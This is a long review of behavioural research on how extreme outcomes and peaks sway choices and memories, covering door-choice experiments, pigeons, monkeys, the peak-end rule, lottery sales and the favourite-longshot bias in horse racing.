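Extreme outcomes can affect choices even when no outcome is rare. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch found this while working with pigeons, as they recall in *Comparative inspiration* (2018). They had tried and failed to get pigeons to show a standard human pattern, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. When they ran the pigeons' procedure on people, the pattern did not appear either.

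For the experiments in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch showed people pictures of coloured doors on a screen. One door always paid 20 points, and another paid 40 or nothing with equal chances. Two more doors took points away in the same amounts. Nobody told the participants any of this. Most trials offered a choice between the two gain doors or between the two loss doors. Some trials paired a gain door with a loss door to check that people had learned which was which, and others showed a single door that they had to click. Without the single-door trials, someone who got nothing on the first try at a risky door might never go back to it.

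The same people also chose between gambles with identical payoffs drawn as pie charts. The 56 students in the analysis took more risks to avoid losses than to make gains with the pie charts, as people usually do, but took more risks for gains than for losses with the doors. Unlucky samples cannot explain the reversal, because the students had received the better outcome on 52% of their clicks on the risky gain door and 50% on the risky loss door. A second experiment withheld feedback during the test, in case the excitement of winning and losing was responsible, and its 27 students still gambled more for gains at the doors.

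Ludvig and Spetch first suggested that people have a separate utility curve for payoffs they learn by experience. They and Madan proposed a different explanation after four more experiments, which they reported in *Extreme Outcomes Sway Risky Decisions from Experience* (2014). According to Madan's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Reward Value on Memory and Decision Making* (2014), one experiment mixed gains and losses, one removed the zero payoffs, and the other two varied the size of the payoffs and how the task framed them. People gambled more on the better pair of doors even when every door paid a gain. For example, they took more risks when choosing between a sure 60 and an even chance of 40 or 80 than between a sure 20 and an even chance of 0 or 40.

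The three psychologists summed this up as the extreme-outcome rule, under which people overweight the best and worst outcomes they meet in a given setting. In the example, the 80 makes people choose one gamble more often, and the 0 makes them choose the other less often. People also gamble on the 0-or-40 door more often when the other doors take points away than when they give larger rewards, which a fixed utility curve cannot explain.

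The worst outcome seems to have a stronger effect than the best. In *Living near the edge* (Ludvig, Madan and colleagues, 2018), 55 people chose between a sure 75 and an even chance of 55 or 95, and between a sure 25 and an even chance of 5 or 45. In the second half of the session, they took the gamble with the 95 in 53% of choices and the gamble with the 5 in 24%. Madan and colleagues see the same imbalance across their experiments, with people strongly avoiding the gamble that contains the worst outcome but nearly indifferent to the one that contains the best. The 95 may still attract people somewhat, since people who read the odds tend to avoid gambles on gains, and the 53% might have been lower without that attraction.

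In all these door experiments, each gamble has the same expected value as the sure payment it is paired with, so the results show which option people prefer but not how many points they would give up to get it.

### Extremes in memory

People may lean this way partly because they remember the extremes better. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, added two memory tests to the end of the door task. They showed each door again and asked for the first number that came to mind, then how often the door had led to each outcome. People named the extreme outcomes more often than the others and thought the extremes had occurred more often. Those with a stronger memory bias also leaned further in their choices.

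The 55 people in the 5-to-95 experiment show how large the bias can be. They judged that the 95 had come up 12 percentage points more often than the 55, and the 5 had come up 37 points more often than the 45, although the true odds were even in both cases. If they believed this, their beliefs alone would explain their choices. Someone who thinks that a gamble pays 5 about 69% of the time and 45 otherwise expects around 17.5 points from it, and should prefer a sure 25. Someone who thinks that the other gamble pays 95 about 56% of the time expects 77.4 points, only slightly more than a sure 75. These beliefs match both the direction of the choices and the imbalance between the two gambles.

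That would mean the preference comes from a wrong estimate rather than a distorted weight. But people's beliefs predicted their choices only moderately well, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.44 in absolute value in the two experiments of this type. People also reported their beliefs after making hundreds of choices, so disliking a door could have changed how they remembered it.

*Comparative inspiration* describes two experiments that come closer to showing that memory affects choice. In one, each outcome had its own picture, and people gambled more after briefly seeing a picture that had accompanied a win. In the other, people who first did an exercise that encouraged them to think in general impressions showed no memory bias for extremes and took fewer risks. By contrast, memory for the extremes did not predict the same people's choices when they read the odds, which fits the idea that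 people consult memory only when they have no description of the odds.

However, people may not retrieve actual past outcomes. Mason, Madan and colleagues (2022), in *Biased confabulation in risky choice*, found that people were very poor at recalling the exact numbers they had encountered. Instead, they came up with plausible numbers that tended towards the extremes of the range. This is a problem for models in which people draw a few stored outcomes and average them, at least if those models assume the stored numbers are accurate.

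### What makes an outcome extreme

In the early experiments, the best and worst outcomes often occurred less frequently than the middle ones. They also had neighbouring values on only one side, which might make them easier to tell apart in memory. *Living near the edge* tests whether these differences explain the effect. In the 5-to-95 gambles, each gamble's extreme and moderate outcomes were equally common and the effect remained, so a difference in frequency was not needed to produce it.

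The researchers also tested whether an extreme payoff has to stand apart from other values to have this effect. They gave some participants two extra risky doors, one paying 6 or 44 and the other 56 or 94, so that the 5 and the 95 each had a neighbour one point away. For a control group, one extra door paid 24 or 26 and the other 74 or 76. The close neighbours didn't weaken the effect, and people treated the 6 and the 94 as extremes as well. The effect seemed to depend on a payoff being near the edge of the range.

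A companion experiment with 205 students, using gains and losses of 15 to 75 points, was much less favourable to the rule. People in the control group took the gamble only 7 percentage points more often for gains than for losses, a barely significant difference, and the two groups combined showed no reliable effect. The researchers suspect that the labels "gain" and "loss" are so easy to remember that people pay less attention to the exact values.

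Holwerda and Newell (2020), in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, asked whether only the best and worst outcomes matter, or whether outcomes have more influence the further they lie from the middle of what people have experienced. They gave 210 students a choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 10 or 90. For some students, the other options paid amounts close to 10, which made 90 the outlier. For the rest, the other options paid close to 90, which made 10 the outlier. If distance from the middle determined an outcome's influence, the first group should have gambled more. If anything, they gambled slightly less, even though the more distant outcome was more likely to come to mind first.

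In a further experiment with 130 students, one risky option paid 0 or 100, the two ends of the range. Other choices included neither extreme, such as a sure 25 or a gamble on 20 or 30, and a sure 75 or a gamble on 70 or 80. The students still gambled more when the payoffs were higher. Widening these gambles to 10 or 40 and 60 or 90 moved some outcomes much closer to 0 and 100 but did not increase the difference in gambling. So neither account fits the choices, and the memory results do not always predict them.

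A simpler possibility is that people gamble more when their options are better than usual for the setting. Moeller and colleagues' theory of prediction errors predicts this because being offered the better pair is a pleasant surprise. The theory could explain the greater risk-taking for high-value doors without assuming extra weight for extremes. But it also predicts a bigger effect for wider gambles, which Holwerda and Newell did not find, and it doesn't explain why people misremember how often the extremes occurred.

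The range that people meet first appears to matter most. In an online experiment with 372 people in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, one main gamble paid 20 or 40 and the other paid 60 or 80. An additional option paid either 5 or 95, which made the other outcomes look moderate, or 45 or 55, which left them at the edges of the range. At the end, people who had never met the 5-or-95 option chose the better gamble 22 percentage points more often than the worse one. The gap was also 22 points for people who met that option only in the later blocks, but 10 points for those who met it from the start.

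Most of that change came from the low-value gamble, which people avoided less when they had seen a 5 from the beginning. The evidence is modest, because a test of all three groups together found no significant difference, and the planned comparisons were significant only in one-sided tests. Something other than being the best or worst outcome may explain the remaining 10 points, as Holwerda and Newell's results suggest.

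Early luck did not have the same lasting influence. In two other experiments in the same paper, with 382 students, some risky doors gave their better outcome 80% of the time at first and 20% of the time later, while others did the reverse. The students adjusted their choices to the odds. Once the odds were even again, those who had started with a run of wins gambled no more on those doors than anyone else. This counts against the popular idea that an early winning streak hooks people on a gamble, at least within a session of 480 trials.

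When people learn payoffs by choosing, their tendency to take more risks for gains than for losses can last for days. In *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, Guo, Simonsen and colleagues (2025) taught 277 people the payoffs of safe and risky options and tested them without feedback up to seven days later. The tendency persisted, though any delay made people slightly more cautious about both gains and losses.

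The effect weakens as the numbers get larger. Madan and colleagues describe experiments by another group in which the safe option paid 2, 20, 200 or 2,000 points and the risky one paid twice as much or nothing. The tendency to gamble more for gains was strongest with small amounts and faded when the payoffs were in the thousands. When the points were worth money, the tendency reversed at the highest level. The exchange rate at that level was ten times lower, so 2,000 points were worth no more than 200 points in the next group down. People therefore seem to have reacted to the size of the numbers. Multiplying every payoff by ten should have changed nothing if all that mattered was whether a payoff was the best or worst in the setting.

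### When the extreme outcome is also rare

Mason and colleagues analysed how 241 students chose between the options below to find out whether rarity or extremity more strongly influences people who learn by experience. After each choice, the students saw what both doors would have paid, so those who avoided the risky door could still see its rare outcomes. The results come from the second half of the session.

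| Risky option | Sure alternative | Rare outcome | Took the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | +4 | Extreme | 24.4% |
| 10% chance of 0, otherwise −40 | −36 | Not extreme | 6.7% |
| 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −4 | Extreme | 79.1% |
| 10% chance of 0, otherwise +40 | +36 | Not extreme | 91.3% |

Rarity had a much larger effect than extremity. Students turned down the 10% chance of winning 40 points about three times out of four and usually risked the 10% chance of losing 40, as if neither outcome was likely. Extremity reduced this neglect of rare outcomes but didn't reverse it. The gambles in the first two rows are the same except that every payoff in the second is 40 points lower, and people took the version with the extreme rare outcome 17.7 percentage points more often. The gambles in the last two rows also differ only by a 40-point shift, and people took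 the risk 12.2 percentage points less often when the rare outcome was an extreme loss.

People may not have given the rare 40 extra weight, though. In the second and fourth rows the common outcome is the extreme one, so giving extremes more weight would push people even further towards ignoring the rare zero. Both comparisons are also between a gain and a loss, and people gambled more for the gain each time, so a general readiness to gamble for gains would produce the same differences.

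Mason and colleagues also simulated the choices with a model that bases each choice on three remembered draws. Unadjusted, it predicts that 27% take the gamble in each of the first two rows. They then raised the chance of drawing an extreme outcome by 5%. If that means 5 percentage points, the predictions become about 39% and 14%. People took both gambles less often than that, but the difference between the two rows was in the predicted direction and roughly the predicted size.

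Because the averages are equal, this experiment cannot show whether jackpots lead people to earn fewer points. He, Rich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When jackpot misleads* by giving one option an average of 36 points and the other 27. In some blocks, one option was a jackpot, which gave points only one time in ten. It gave 360 if it was the better option and 270 if it was the worse one. The other options gave a constant amount, gave points nine times in ten, or followed a bell curve around their average.

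The 32 participants made 50 choices in each of 14 blocks and saw the payoffs of both options every time. They chose jackpot options less than half the time, and less often than any other kind. They were about equally likely to choose a jackpot option whether it was better or worse than the alternative, though with the other kinds of option, their choices did depend on which was better.

People picked the better option less reliably when the worse one was a jackpot than when it was of another kind, even though neglecting jackpots should have protected them from bad ones. Choosing the worse jackpot lost them an average of 9 points each time, and these mistakes are the nearest thing in these human experiments to an outlier-driven preference. But they were a minority of choices. If someone takes the jackpot option a third of the time in either case, they lose an average of 3 points per choice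 when it is the worse option and 6 when it is the better one. Overall, then, people lost more by passing up good jackpots than by choosing bad ones.

He and colleagues conclude that people partly stop comparing values when a jackpot is on offer. In the best-fitting models, a fixed tendency towards or away from the jackpot influenced choices more than the learned values did. They see the poor accuracy as evidence against a pure underweighting account, which implies that a bad jackpot would be especially easy to reject.

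People might also produce these results by relying on a few memories. A model with three remembered draws predicts that people take the jackpot 27% of the time whether it is a 270 against a constant 36 or a 360 against a constant 27, so its prediction doesn't depend on which option is better. It also predicts more mistakes with the 270 jackpot than with a 90% chance of 30, because a single remembered 270 is enough to make people choose the jackpot, whereas no sample of 30s and zeros averages more than 36. If people rely on a few recent memories, they should choose the jackpot more often soon after it has paid out, but a fixed tendency to choose it would not change after a payout.

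### Pigeons, jackpots and signals

In *Reward context determines risky choice in pigeons and humans*, Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2014) gave six hungry pigeons a version of the door task with food. The birds chose by walking into one side or the other of a small arena, where coloured markers indicated what was behind each one. The low-value choice was between one cup of food and an even chance of none or two. The high-value choice was between three cups and an even chance of two or four. The study also had 27 people make equivalent choices between doors, with 20 points in place of each cup.

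Both species took the risk about 35 percentage points more often in the high-value choice. The extreme-outcome rule predicts this, since four cups is the best outcome and none is the worst. As in the human experiments, the averages were equal, so the birds' preference did not affect how much food they got on average. Later experiments, summarised by Madan and colleagues, suggest that pigeons and people may have different reasons for the preference. When every option gave at least some reward, people still gambled more in the high-value choice, but pigeons did not. The birds may simply have been avoiding the chance of getting nothing.

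In a different experiment, by Zentall and Stagner, pigeons chose between two options. The first turned on a green light 20% of the time, followed by ten pellets of food, and a red light the rest of the time, followed by nothing. The second always gave three pellets after a light of its own. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* reports that the pigeons preferred the first option, even though it gave them an average of two pellets, a third less than the second. The first option would have had to give ten pellets at least 30% of the time to provide as much food as the second.

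This is a clear case of animals choosing an option with one large reward over another that gives more in total. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* presents it as an analogue of human gambling and points out that entertainment, which gamblers often give as their reason, should not matter to a hungry animal working for food. But the result may depend less on the ten pellets than on the green light that signals them.

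The lights come on only after the bird has chosen, so it can't use them to get more food, but they still have a large effect on its choices. Smith, Beckmann and Zentall (2017), in *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, offered birds a large but uncertain reward or a smaller certain one. One group got a distinctive signal before each win, while the other group's signal carried no information about the outcome. As losses became more likely, the birds without an informative signal chose the large reward less often, as animals usually do in such experiments, but the birds with the win signal kept choosing it.

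A signal can have this effect without any jackpot. In *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (Smith, Bailey and colleagues, 2016), one option led half the time to a signal that food was certain and half the time to a blackout that meant no food. The other always led to a signal that meant a 50% chance of food. The two options delivered food equally often, but the pigeons strongly preferred the first. They still preferred it when the researchers cut the frequency of its food signal to 25% and then to 12.5%. At 12.5%, it delivered food only a quarter as often as the other option.

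The pigeons seem to judge an option by how good its best signal is and largely ignore how rarely that signal appears. This severe neglect of probability works in the opposite direction from the human neglect of rare outcomes, in which people act as if the jackpot will not come. In Zentall and Stagner's experiment, the jackpot option had both the larger reward and the more reliable signal, so the preference does not show that ten pellets would attract pigeons without the green light. Results from the unsignalled birds in the 2017 experiment suggest that a large reward alone would not keep pigeons choosing an option once the reward became unlikely enough.

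People are less consistent than pigeons in a similar task. *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* describes an earlier video game in which players chose between two planetary systems and tried to kill as many enemy generals as possible. One system gave informative signals but yielded fewer kills over time. Students who said they gambled chose it 56.5% of the time, compared with 23% for those who said they did not, so the gamblers lost more points. Even the gamblers split their choices fairly evenly, whereas the pigeons clearly preferred the worse option.

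## Experiments on how sequences of rewards are remembered and judged

At the doors and in the pigeon arena, each choice led to one payoff. Many rewards come in a series, like the days of a holiday or the ten steps of the peak path, and anyone deciding whether to repeat the series has to form one overall impression of it. People often seem to form that impression without adding up the rewards, even though someone who wants the largest total should add them up.

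The peak-end rule states that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final moment, so it predicts a preference for a sequence with a high peak over a steady one. Duration neglect is the related finding that the length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. The best-known experiments change the end of an experience and leave its peak the same, so they provide less evidence about outliers than the rule's name suggests.

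### A longer trial with a milder end

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice, once with each hand. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the students kept their hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant. The order of the trials varied, and the students turned a dial throughout to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

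The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another 30 seconds, yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose it. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

Most of the students could tell which trial had lasted longer, but this correlated only weakly with their choice (0.16). Their choice correlated much more strongly with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable overall (0.80), and on average they wrongly remembered the long trial as less uncomfortable. This looks more like a wrong estimate than an unusual goal. Kahneman and his co-authors call the choice a mistake and doubt that anyone who had just finished the first 60 seconds would choose another 30 seconds in the water over a dry towel.

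Peak discomfort cannot explain why most students chose the long trial, because it was about the same in both trials. The students' average discomfort rating was 8.4 after 60 seconds in each trial, and it fell by 2.65 points during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. If discomfort peaked at about the 60-second mark, the mean of peak and end was 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 chose it.

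An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, described by Kahneman and colleagues, used numbers instead of pain. People read series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given by someone every five minutes, and judged how bad each episode had been. They judged 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it has the same ratings plus an extra 4. Adding the 4 lowers the plain average only from 5 to 4.75, but it lowers the mean of peak and end from 8 to 6, so the peak-end rule better explains the size of the difference. Both series peak at 8, so here too the difference in judgements came from the ending. Across all the series, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%.

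### One gift or two

Pleasant experiences are a closer test of how people add up rewards. In 2008, Do, Rupert and Wolford gave students either a DVD they had rated highly or a highly rated DVD followed by a more average one. They also gave trick-or-treating children either a chocolate bar or a chocolate bar and then bubblegum. In both experiments, people who got only the good gift were more satisfied than those who got both.

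These experiments were small. In *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, Mah and Bernstein (2019) calculate that the DVD experiment had about a 53% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and the Halloween experiment about a 30% chance. They ran three larger experiments with a total of 988 people aged 2 to 97.

In the first experiment, 560 people got a Mars bar, a lollipop, or both in one order or the other, and rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale of smiley faces. The average rating was 5.72 for the Mars bar alone, 4.53 for the lollipop alone, and 5.76 for the Mars bar followed by the lollipop. If people had followed the peak-end rule, averaging the best gift and the last, that sequence would have scored about 5.1. The Bayes factor was 12, meaning the results were 12 times more probable if adding the lollipop made no difference than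 if the peak-end rule held.

The other two experiments were less decisive. Among 203 students, the average rating was 6.02 for the Mars bar and 5.90 for the pair, with a Bayes factor of 3.21 for no effect. In the third experiment, which used toys, children aged 8 to 15 rated three magnetic rocks 6.04 and the rocks plus a wooden craft stick 5.50. The rule predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the Bayes factor of 0.53 only slightly favoured the rule. The three experiments combined favoured no effect by a factor of 7.77.

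This is fairly good evidence that a lesser gift does not spoil a better one. It doesn't show that people add gifts up, though. The lollipop was worth something to people who got it alone, but adding it to a Mars bar raised the rating by only 0.04 points. Someone who judged the pair by its better item would have answered the same way. (The scale also stops at 7, which left little room for a second gift to raise the score.)

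People in these experiments also rated only the gift or pair of gifts they received and did not have to choose between one gift and two, so even the original result does not show that anyone would turn down the bubblegum. They gave their ratings almost immediately, before eating the sweets, so they had little to remember. Mah and Bernstein suggest that the rule may apply only to longer and more complicated experiences.

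### Sequences of payments

When the rewards are money, the experimenter knows which sequence pays the most. Langer, Sarin and Weber (2000), in *The retrospective evaluation of payment sequences*, found that people who just received a series of payments mostly chose the series with the highest total. When the payments depended on how well they did at strenuous tasks, they often didn't choose the highest total, and they largely neglected duration and gave some extra weight to the end. The number of large losses in a series also strongly affected how attractive people found it. People can evidently add up payments reasonably well, but they seem to do it less when the payments come with effort and feeling.

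The order of payments can lead people to choose less money, even when no effort is involved. Vestergaard and Schultz (2020), in *Retrospective Valuation of Experienced Outcome Encoded in Distinct Reward Representations*, showed 27 men pairs of coin streams and asked which stream they preferred, with real money at stake. The coins varied in size and appeared about three times a second. When two streams had the same number of coins, the men chose the one with coins of increasing size 63% of the time. In the main task, one stream contained all the coins in the other plus up to four more, but one stream ran from large to small and the other from small to large. The men sometimes earned less because they chose the shorter stream when its coins increased in size.

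They did not neglect duration, however. When the coins neither grew nor shrank over the stream, the men preferred the longer stream 81% of the time. Vestergaard and Schultz explain both findings with a leaky memory, in which each new reward adds to a running impression that is constantly fading:

$$y_n = (1-a)\,y_{n-1} + x_n.$$

Here $x_n$ is the latest reward, $y_n$ is the impression after it, and $a$ is the share of the earlier impression that leaks away at each step. If $a$ is zero, the final impression equals the total; otherwise, later rewards count for more.

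A large enough leak would also make someone prefer the peak path. If 20% of the impression leaks away at each step, the steady path ends at 8.9 and the peak path at 8.1. At 30%, the steady path ends at 6.5 and the peak path at 6.8, but the 10 at step three contributes only 0.8 of that 6.8, and the other 6 come from the last step. The person would seem to choose the path for its peak, even though they had almost forgotten it. Moving the 6 to an earlier step would show that the peak wasn't the reason, because the person would then prefer the steady path again.

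The men may have used a different shortcut. After the experiment, most said they had tended to sort the coins into two or three sizes and choose mainly by the number of large ones. Large losses had a similar influence in Langer's experiment. Counting large rewards differs from the peak-end rule, which considers only one peak however many there are, but it could also lead someone to pass up a larger total made of small amounts.

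### What a correlation can show

Most of the evidence for the peak-end rule comes from studies that compare people's ratings during an experience with their overall judgement afterwards. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found an average correlation of 0.581 between the peak-end measure and the overall judgement (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661). This effect is large by the usual standards and accounts for about a third of the variation in people's judgements. But the average rating across all moments predicted the judgements about as well.

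The two predictors are hard to separate because experiences with better peaks usually have better averages too. Suppose someone rates three days at four moments each, as 1-2-3-2, 3-4-5-4 and 5-6-7-6. The totals are 8, 16 and 24, and the peak-end averages are 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5. Even if this person judges each day only by its total, the judgements will correlate perfectly with the peak-end averages, so a high correlation cannot show that people ignore the total.

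In *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked 324 patients about different parts of a visit to the doctor. Patients' trust in the doctor correlated 0.86 with their rating of the end of the visit, 0.84 with their rating of the visit as it went along, and 0.83 with their rating of its high points. The three correlations are too close to show which part of the visit mattered most, especially since each patient rated everything in one sitting.

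The findings on duration are better evidence that people don't judge an experience by adding up its moments. The meta-analysis found that the length of an experience had essentially no effect on how people judged it, whereas length should matter to someone who adds up the moments. This fits the peak-end rule, but it also fits plain averaging. The two differ on the ten-step paths, where plain averaging favours the steady one, so a person can neglect duration without preferring the path with the peak.

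A few studies do find a clear gap between the two predictors. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (Xie and Li, 2026), 32 students learned four or eight words with a phone app. Their overall feeling about the task correlated 0.761 with the mean of the peak and end ratings, but only 0.314 with the average rating across all pages. However, the study was small, and the students rated the pages after the task, while watching a recording of it, so they may have based those ratings partly on the same memories as their overall rating.

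### Monkeys, juice and a four-second delay

The rules are easier to tell apart when the experimenter sets every reward. In *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (2014) gave three rhesus monkeys short sequences of juice, usually five squirts half a second apart. After each sequence, the monkey could get it again or switch to a familiar alternative of five equal squirts. By varying the size of the equal squirts, the researchers estimated how much each sequence was worth to the monkey.

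All three monkeys valued 2-2-2-8 more highly than 2-2-2-8-1, where each unit is a hundredth of a millilitre of juice. The final squirt lowered the value of the sequence even though it raised the total from 14 units to 15. The monkeys also preferred 2-2-2-8-0 to 2-2-2-8-1, which takes just as long, so impatience for the next trial does not fully explain the effect. Even a final squirt of 2 slightly lowered the value of the sequence.

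The monkeys preferred the sequence with less juice, but the largest squirt was the same in both sequences, as the worst moment was in the cold-water trials. Adding the 1 lowers the average squirt from 3.5 to 3, so a monkey that averaged would make the same choice. But averaging can't be the whole explanation. Among sequences with one squirt of 8 and four of 2, the monkeys placed a higher value on those where the 8 came later, although the average was always the same. When the researchers made all the squirts random, the later ones again had more influence on the choice.

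A leaky memory would explain why late rewards count for more, but not why the monkeys disliked a final reward of 1 and did not seem to mind a final reward of 0. If the memory leaked steadily with time, ending on no reward should have been worse than ending on a small one. Perhaps the monkeys didn't treat the empty step as part of the sequence.

To test the effect of the peak, Blanchard and colleagues compared sequences such as 2-2-8-2-2 and 2-4-4-4-2, which have the same total and the same end. When the monkeys chose within a second of the last squirt, they preferred the flatter sequence, though the preference was not significant in one of the three. When the researchers left the screen blank for four seconds before the choice, all three monkeys preferred the sequence with the 8.

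This reversal is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a peak can gain weight in memory. A leaky memory would not produce it, because four more seconds of leaking would shrink every reward in the sequence by the same proportion. Leaking would, however, make the monkeys less keen to repeat the sequences in general, which was the delay's other effect. For the preference to reverse, the monkeys probably had to remember the 8 better than the 4s after the delay. People who choose repeatedly between gambles also remember extreme payoffs better than moderate ones.

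Both sequences gave 16 units of juice, so the monkeys lost no juice by preferring the one with the peak. To test whether a peak can outweigh a larger total, the researchers would have had to enlarge the flat sequence, for example to 2-5-5-5-2, and see whether the monkeys still preferred the sequence with the 8 after a delay.

The study also used only three monkeys, and others have behaved differently. In an earlier experiment, three other rhesus monkeys preferred sequences that started with the better reward. Blanchard's team suspects that those monkeys had too little practice to understand the task, since they had about 30 trials a day for three days, while the team's own monkeys had at least 1,000 training trials. That may be right, but the team's findings still come from very experienced animals.

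### How much people rely on memory

People can judge a sequence as it unfolds by keeping a running average. In *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) showed people sequences of seven two-digit numbers and asked them to bid for each sequence in an auction and, in some conditions, to recall the numbers. In the experiment that required both tasks on every trial, most people's bids depended at least partly on the numbers they had seen, including those they could not recall. Only a few people seemed to rely on recall alone.

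If most people keep a running average, a memorable peak should influence their judgement less. But participants in this experiment were told that a sequence was worth the average of its numbers. The experiment therefore shows that people can average when asked to, but not how they judge a holiday or a medical procedure, for which nobody has given them a rule.

Delay may also change which parts of a sequence people rely on. Mason and colleagues cite work by Montgomery and Unnava in which a pause after a sequence made people remember its beginning better than its end and give the beginning more weight in their judgements. With the monkeys, delay favoured the peak instead, so although memory seems to matter in both cases, it does not always favour extremes.

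### Ordinary days, long delays and mixed feelings

The peak-end rule is least accurate for everyday experiences. Li and colleagues review a study of whole days in three national samples. People's average feeling, weighted by how long each episode lasted, best predicted how they judged the day. The end of the day hardly mattered, and the peaks mattered mainly when people compared one day with another. In research on holidays of 2 to 16 days, the average again best predicted how happy people remembered being, both right after the holiday and a month later. When people judged meals, they neglected duration but showed little peak or end effect. Duration can also affect judgments when something draws attention to it.

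The time between an experience and the judgement matters too. In another holiday study, peaks and ends predicted people's memories after one day and three weeks, but not after seven weeks. By then people may have relied more on general knowledge, such as whether they usually enjoy the seaside, than on particular moments. Results from monkeys over four seconds are therefore weak evidence about memories that are weeks old. Blanchard and colleagues similarly note that working memory lasts a few minutes at most, so it can't explain how people judge a colonoscopy they had months ago.

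Mixed experiences are another difficulty for the peak-end rule, because they have both a good extreme and a bad one. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film in which the viewer is an android just brought to life by two scientists. The scientists are delighted at first, but one kills the other and then unplugs the viewer. The students retold the story and rated how pleasant and how exciting each part was. They also rated the whole film, both then and a week later. Averages over all the parts predicted these overall ratings better than the most pleasant moment or the ending did. The film was less than 15 minutes long, with a clear peak and a dramatic end, so it should have suited the peak-end rule better than an ordinary day does.

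## Evidence from lotteries, betting and stock markets

Lottery players, racetrack bettors and some investors put their own money on options that offer a rare large prize but return less on average than the alternatives. Americans spent more than 113 billion dollars on lottery products in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Axios' *Mega Millions increases ticket price to $5, overhauls lottery* (2025). In most of the experiments where people learned payoffs by trying the options, they neglected rare jackpots. Lottery players, by contrast, read about the prize before they buy and will almost certainly never win it. Someone who bought one ticket for each of Mega Millions' two weekly draws would wait nearly three million years on average for a jackpot, so players learn almost nothing about it from repeated play.

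### Lottery sales and the size of the jackpot

US state lotteries paid out 60% of the money staked in 2019, according to *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2023). The two big multi-state games, Mega Millions and Powerball, returned only around 30% on average, and the chance of winning the jackpot was about 1 in 300 million.

To find out what makes people buy these tickets, the economists used the fact that an unwon jackpot rolls over to the next draw. For a given number of tickets sold, whether anyone wins is a matter of luck, so a rollover changes the prize much as an experimenter would. In California the second prize also rolls over, so they could run the same test on a smaller prize. To measure the effect of price, they looked at what happened when each game's ticket price rose from $1 to $2.

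| Change to a ticket | Change in number sold |
|---|---|
| Jackpot worth 10 cents more on average | Up about 19% |
| Price 10 cents lower | Up about 5% |
| Second prize worth 10 cents more on average | No detectable change |

Someone who cared only about expected value would treat these three changes alike, and someone who disliked risk would prefer the price cut. The second prize was also large enough to matter. In 2014, Powerball's second prize in California ranged from $183,000 to $7.7 million, and at its highest it added about a dollar to the expected value of a ticket.

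In the model Lockwood and colleagues fitted to these results, buyers give the jackpot 221 times the weight its probability warrants. The usual weighting curves from prospect theory don't fit, because they imply that sales should respond more to the second prize than to the jackpot. One formula that fits adds a fixed amount to the top prize's weight, however unlikely that prize is, and weights the other prizes in proportion to their probabilities. Buyers also seem to pay little attention to the odds. When the two games made the jackpot harder to win without changing the ticket price, sales followed the size of the jackpot rather than its expected value.

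The second prize may also fail to affect sales simply because few people know how big it is. Lotteries advertise the jackpot on billboards, but a Californian who wanted to know the next second prize had to look up the last one and guess how much it had grown. Lotteries may not advertise the second prize because buyers wouldn't care about it. Very large jackpots also get news coverage. Some of the 221-fold weight may therefore come from which prizes people hear about, not from how they weigh prizes they know.

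A more recent price rise gives only suggestive evidence. Mega Millions went from 2 dollars to 5 in April 2025, with a promise of bigger jackpots. *Mega Millions sales down 24% in Massachusetts* (CBS News, 2026) reports that sales in the state fell from 111 million dollars to 85 million over the following year. At the higher price, the number of tickets sold must have fallen by more than half. The state lottery blames the jackpots, which the organisers had expected to average more than 800 million dollars. Only one reached that level. Buyers faced both a higher price and disappointing jackpots, so the figures can't show which mattered more.

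### Longshots at the racetrack

Bets on outsiders lose a larger share of the stake than bets on favourites. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, and Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, measured it in more than five million starts by horses in US races between 1992 and 2001. Backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random lost 23%, and backing horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%. At exactly 100 to 1, a 61% loss means the horse wins about once in 259 races, but it would have to win once in 101 for its backers to break even. The pattern also appears in Britain and Australia, but studies of races in Hong Kong and Japan did not find it.

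One explanation is that bettors know the chances and like risk, so a win of 100 dollars is worth more to them than 100 wins of 1 dollar. Another is that they value every dollar equally but treat a chance of 1 in 259 as if it were about 1 in 101. Economists can't use simple bets on the winner to distinguish between these explanations, because they can always fit the returns at every level of odds with either a utility curve or a curve of perceived probabilities.

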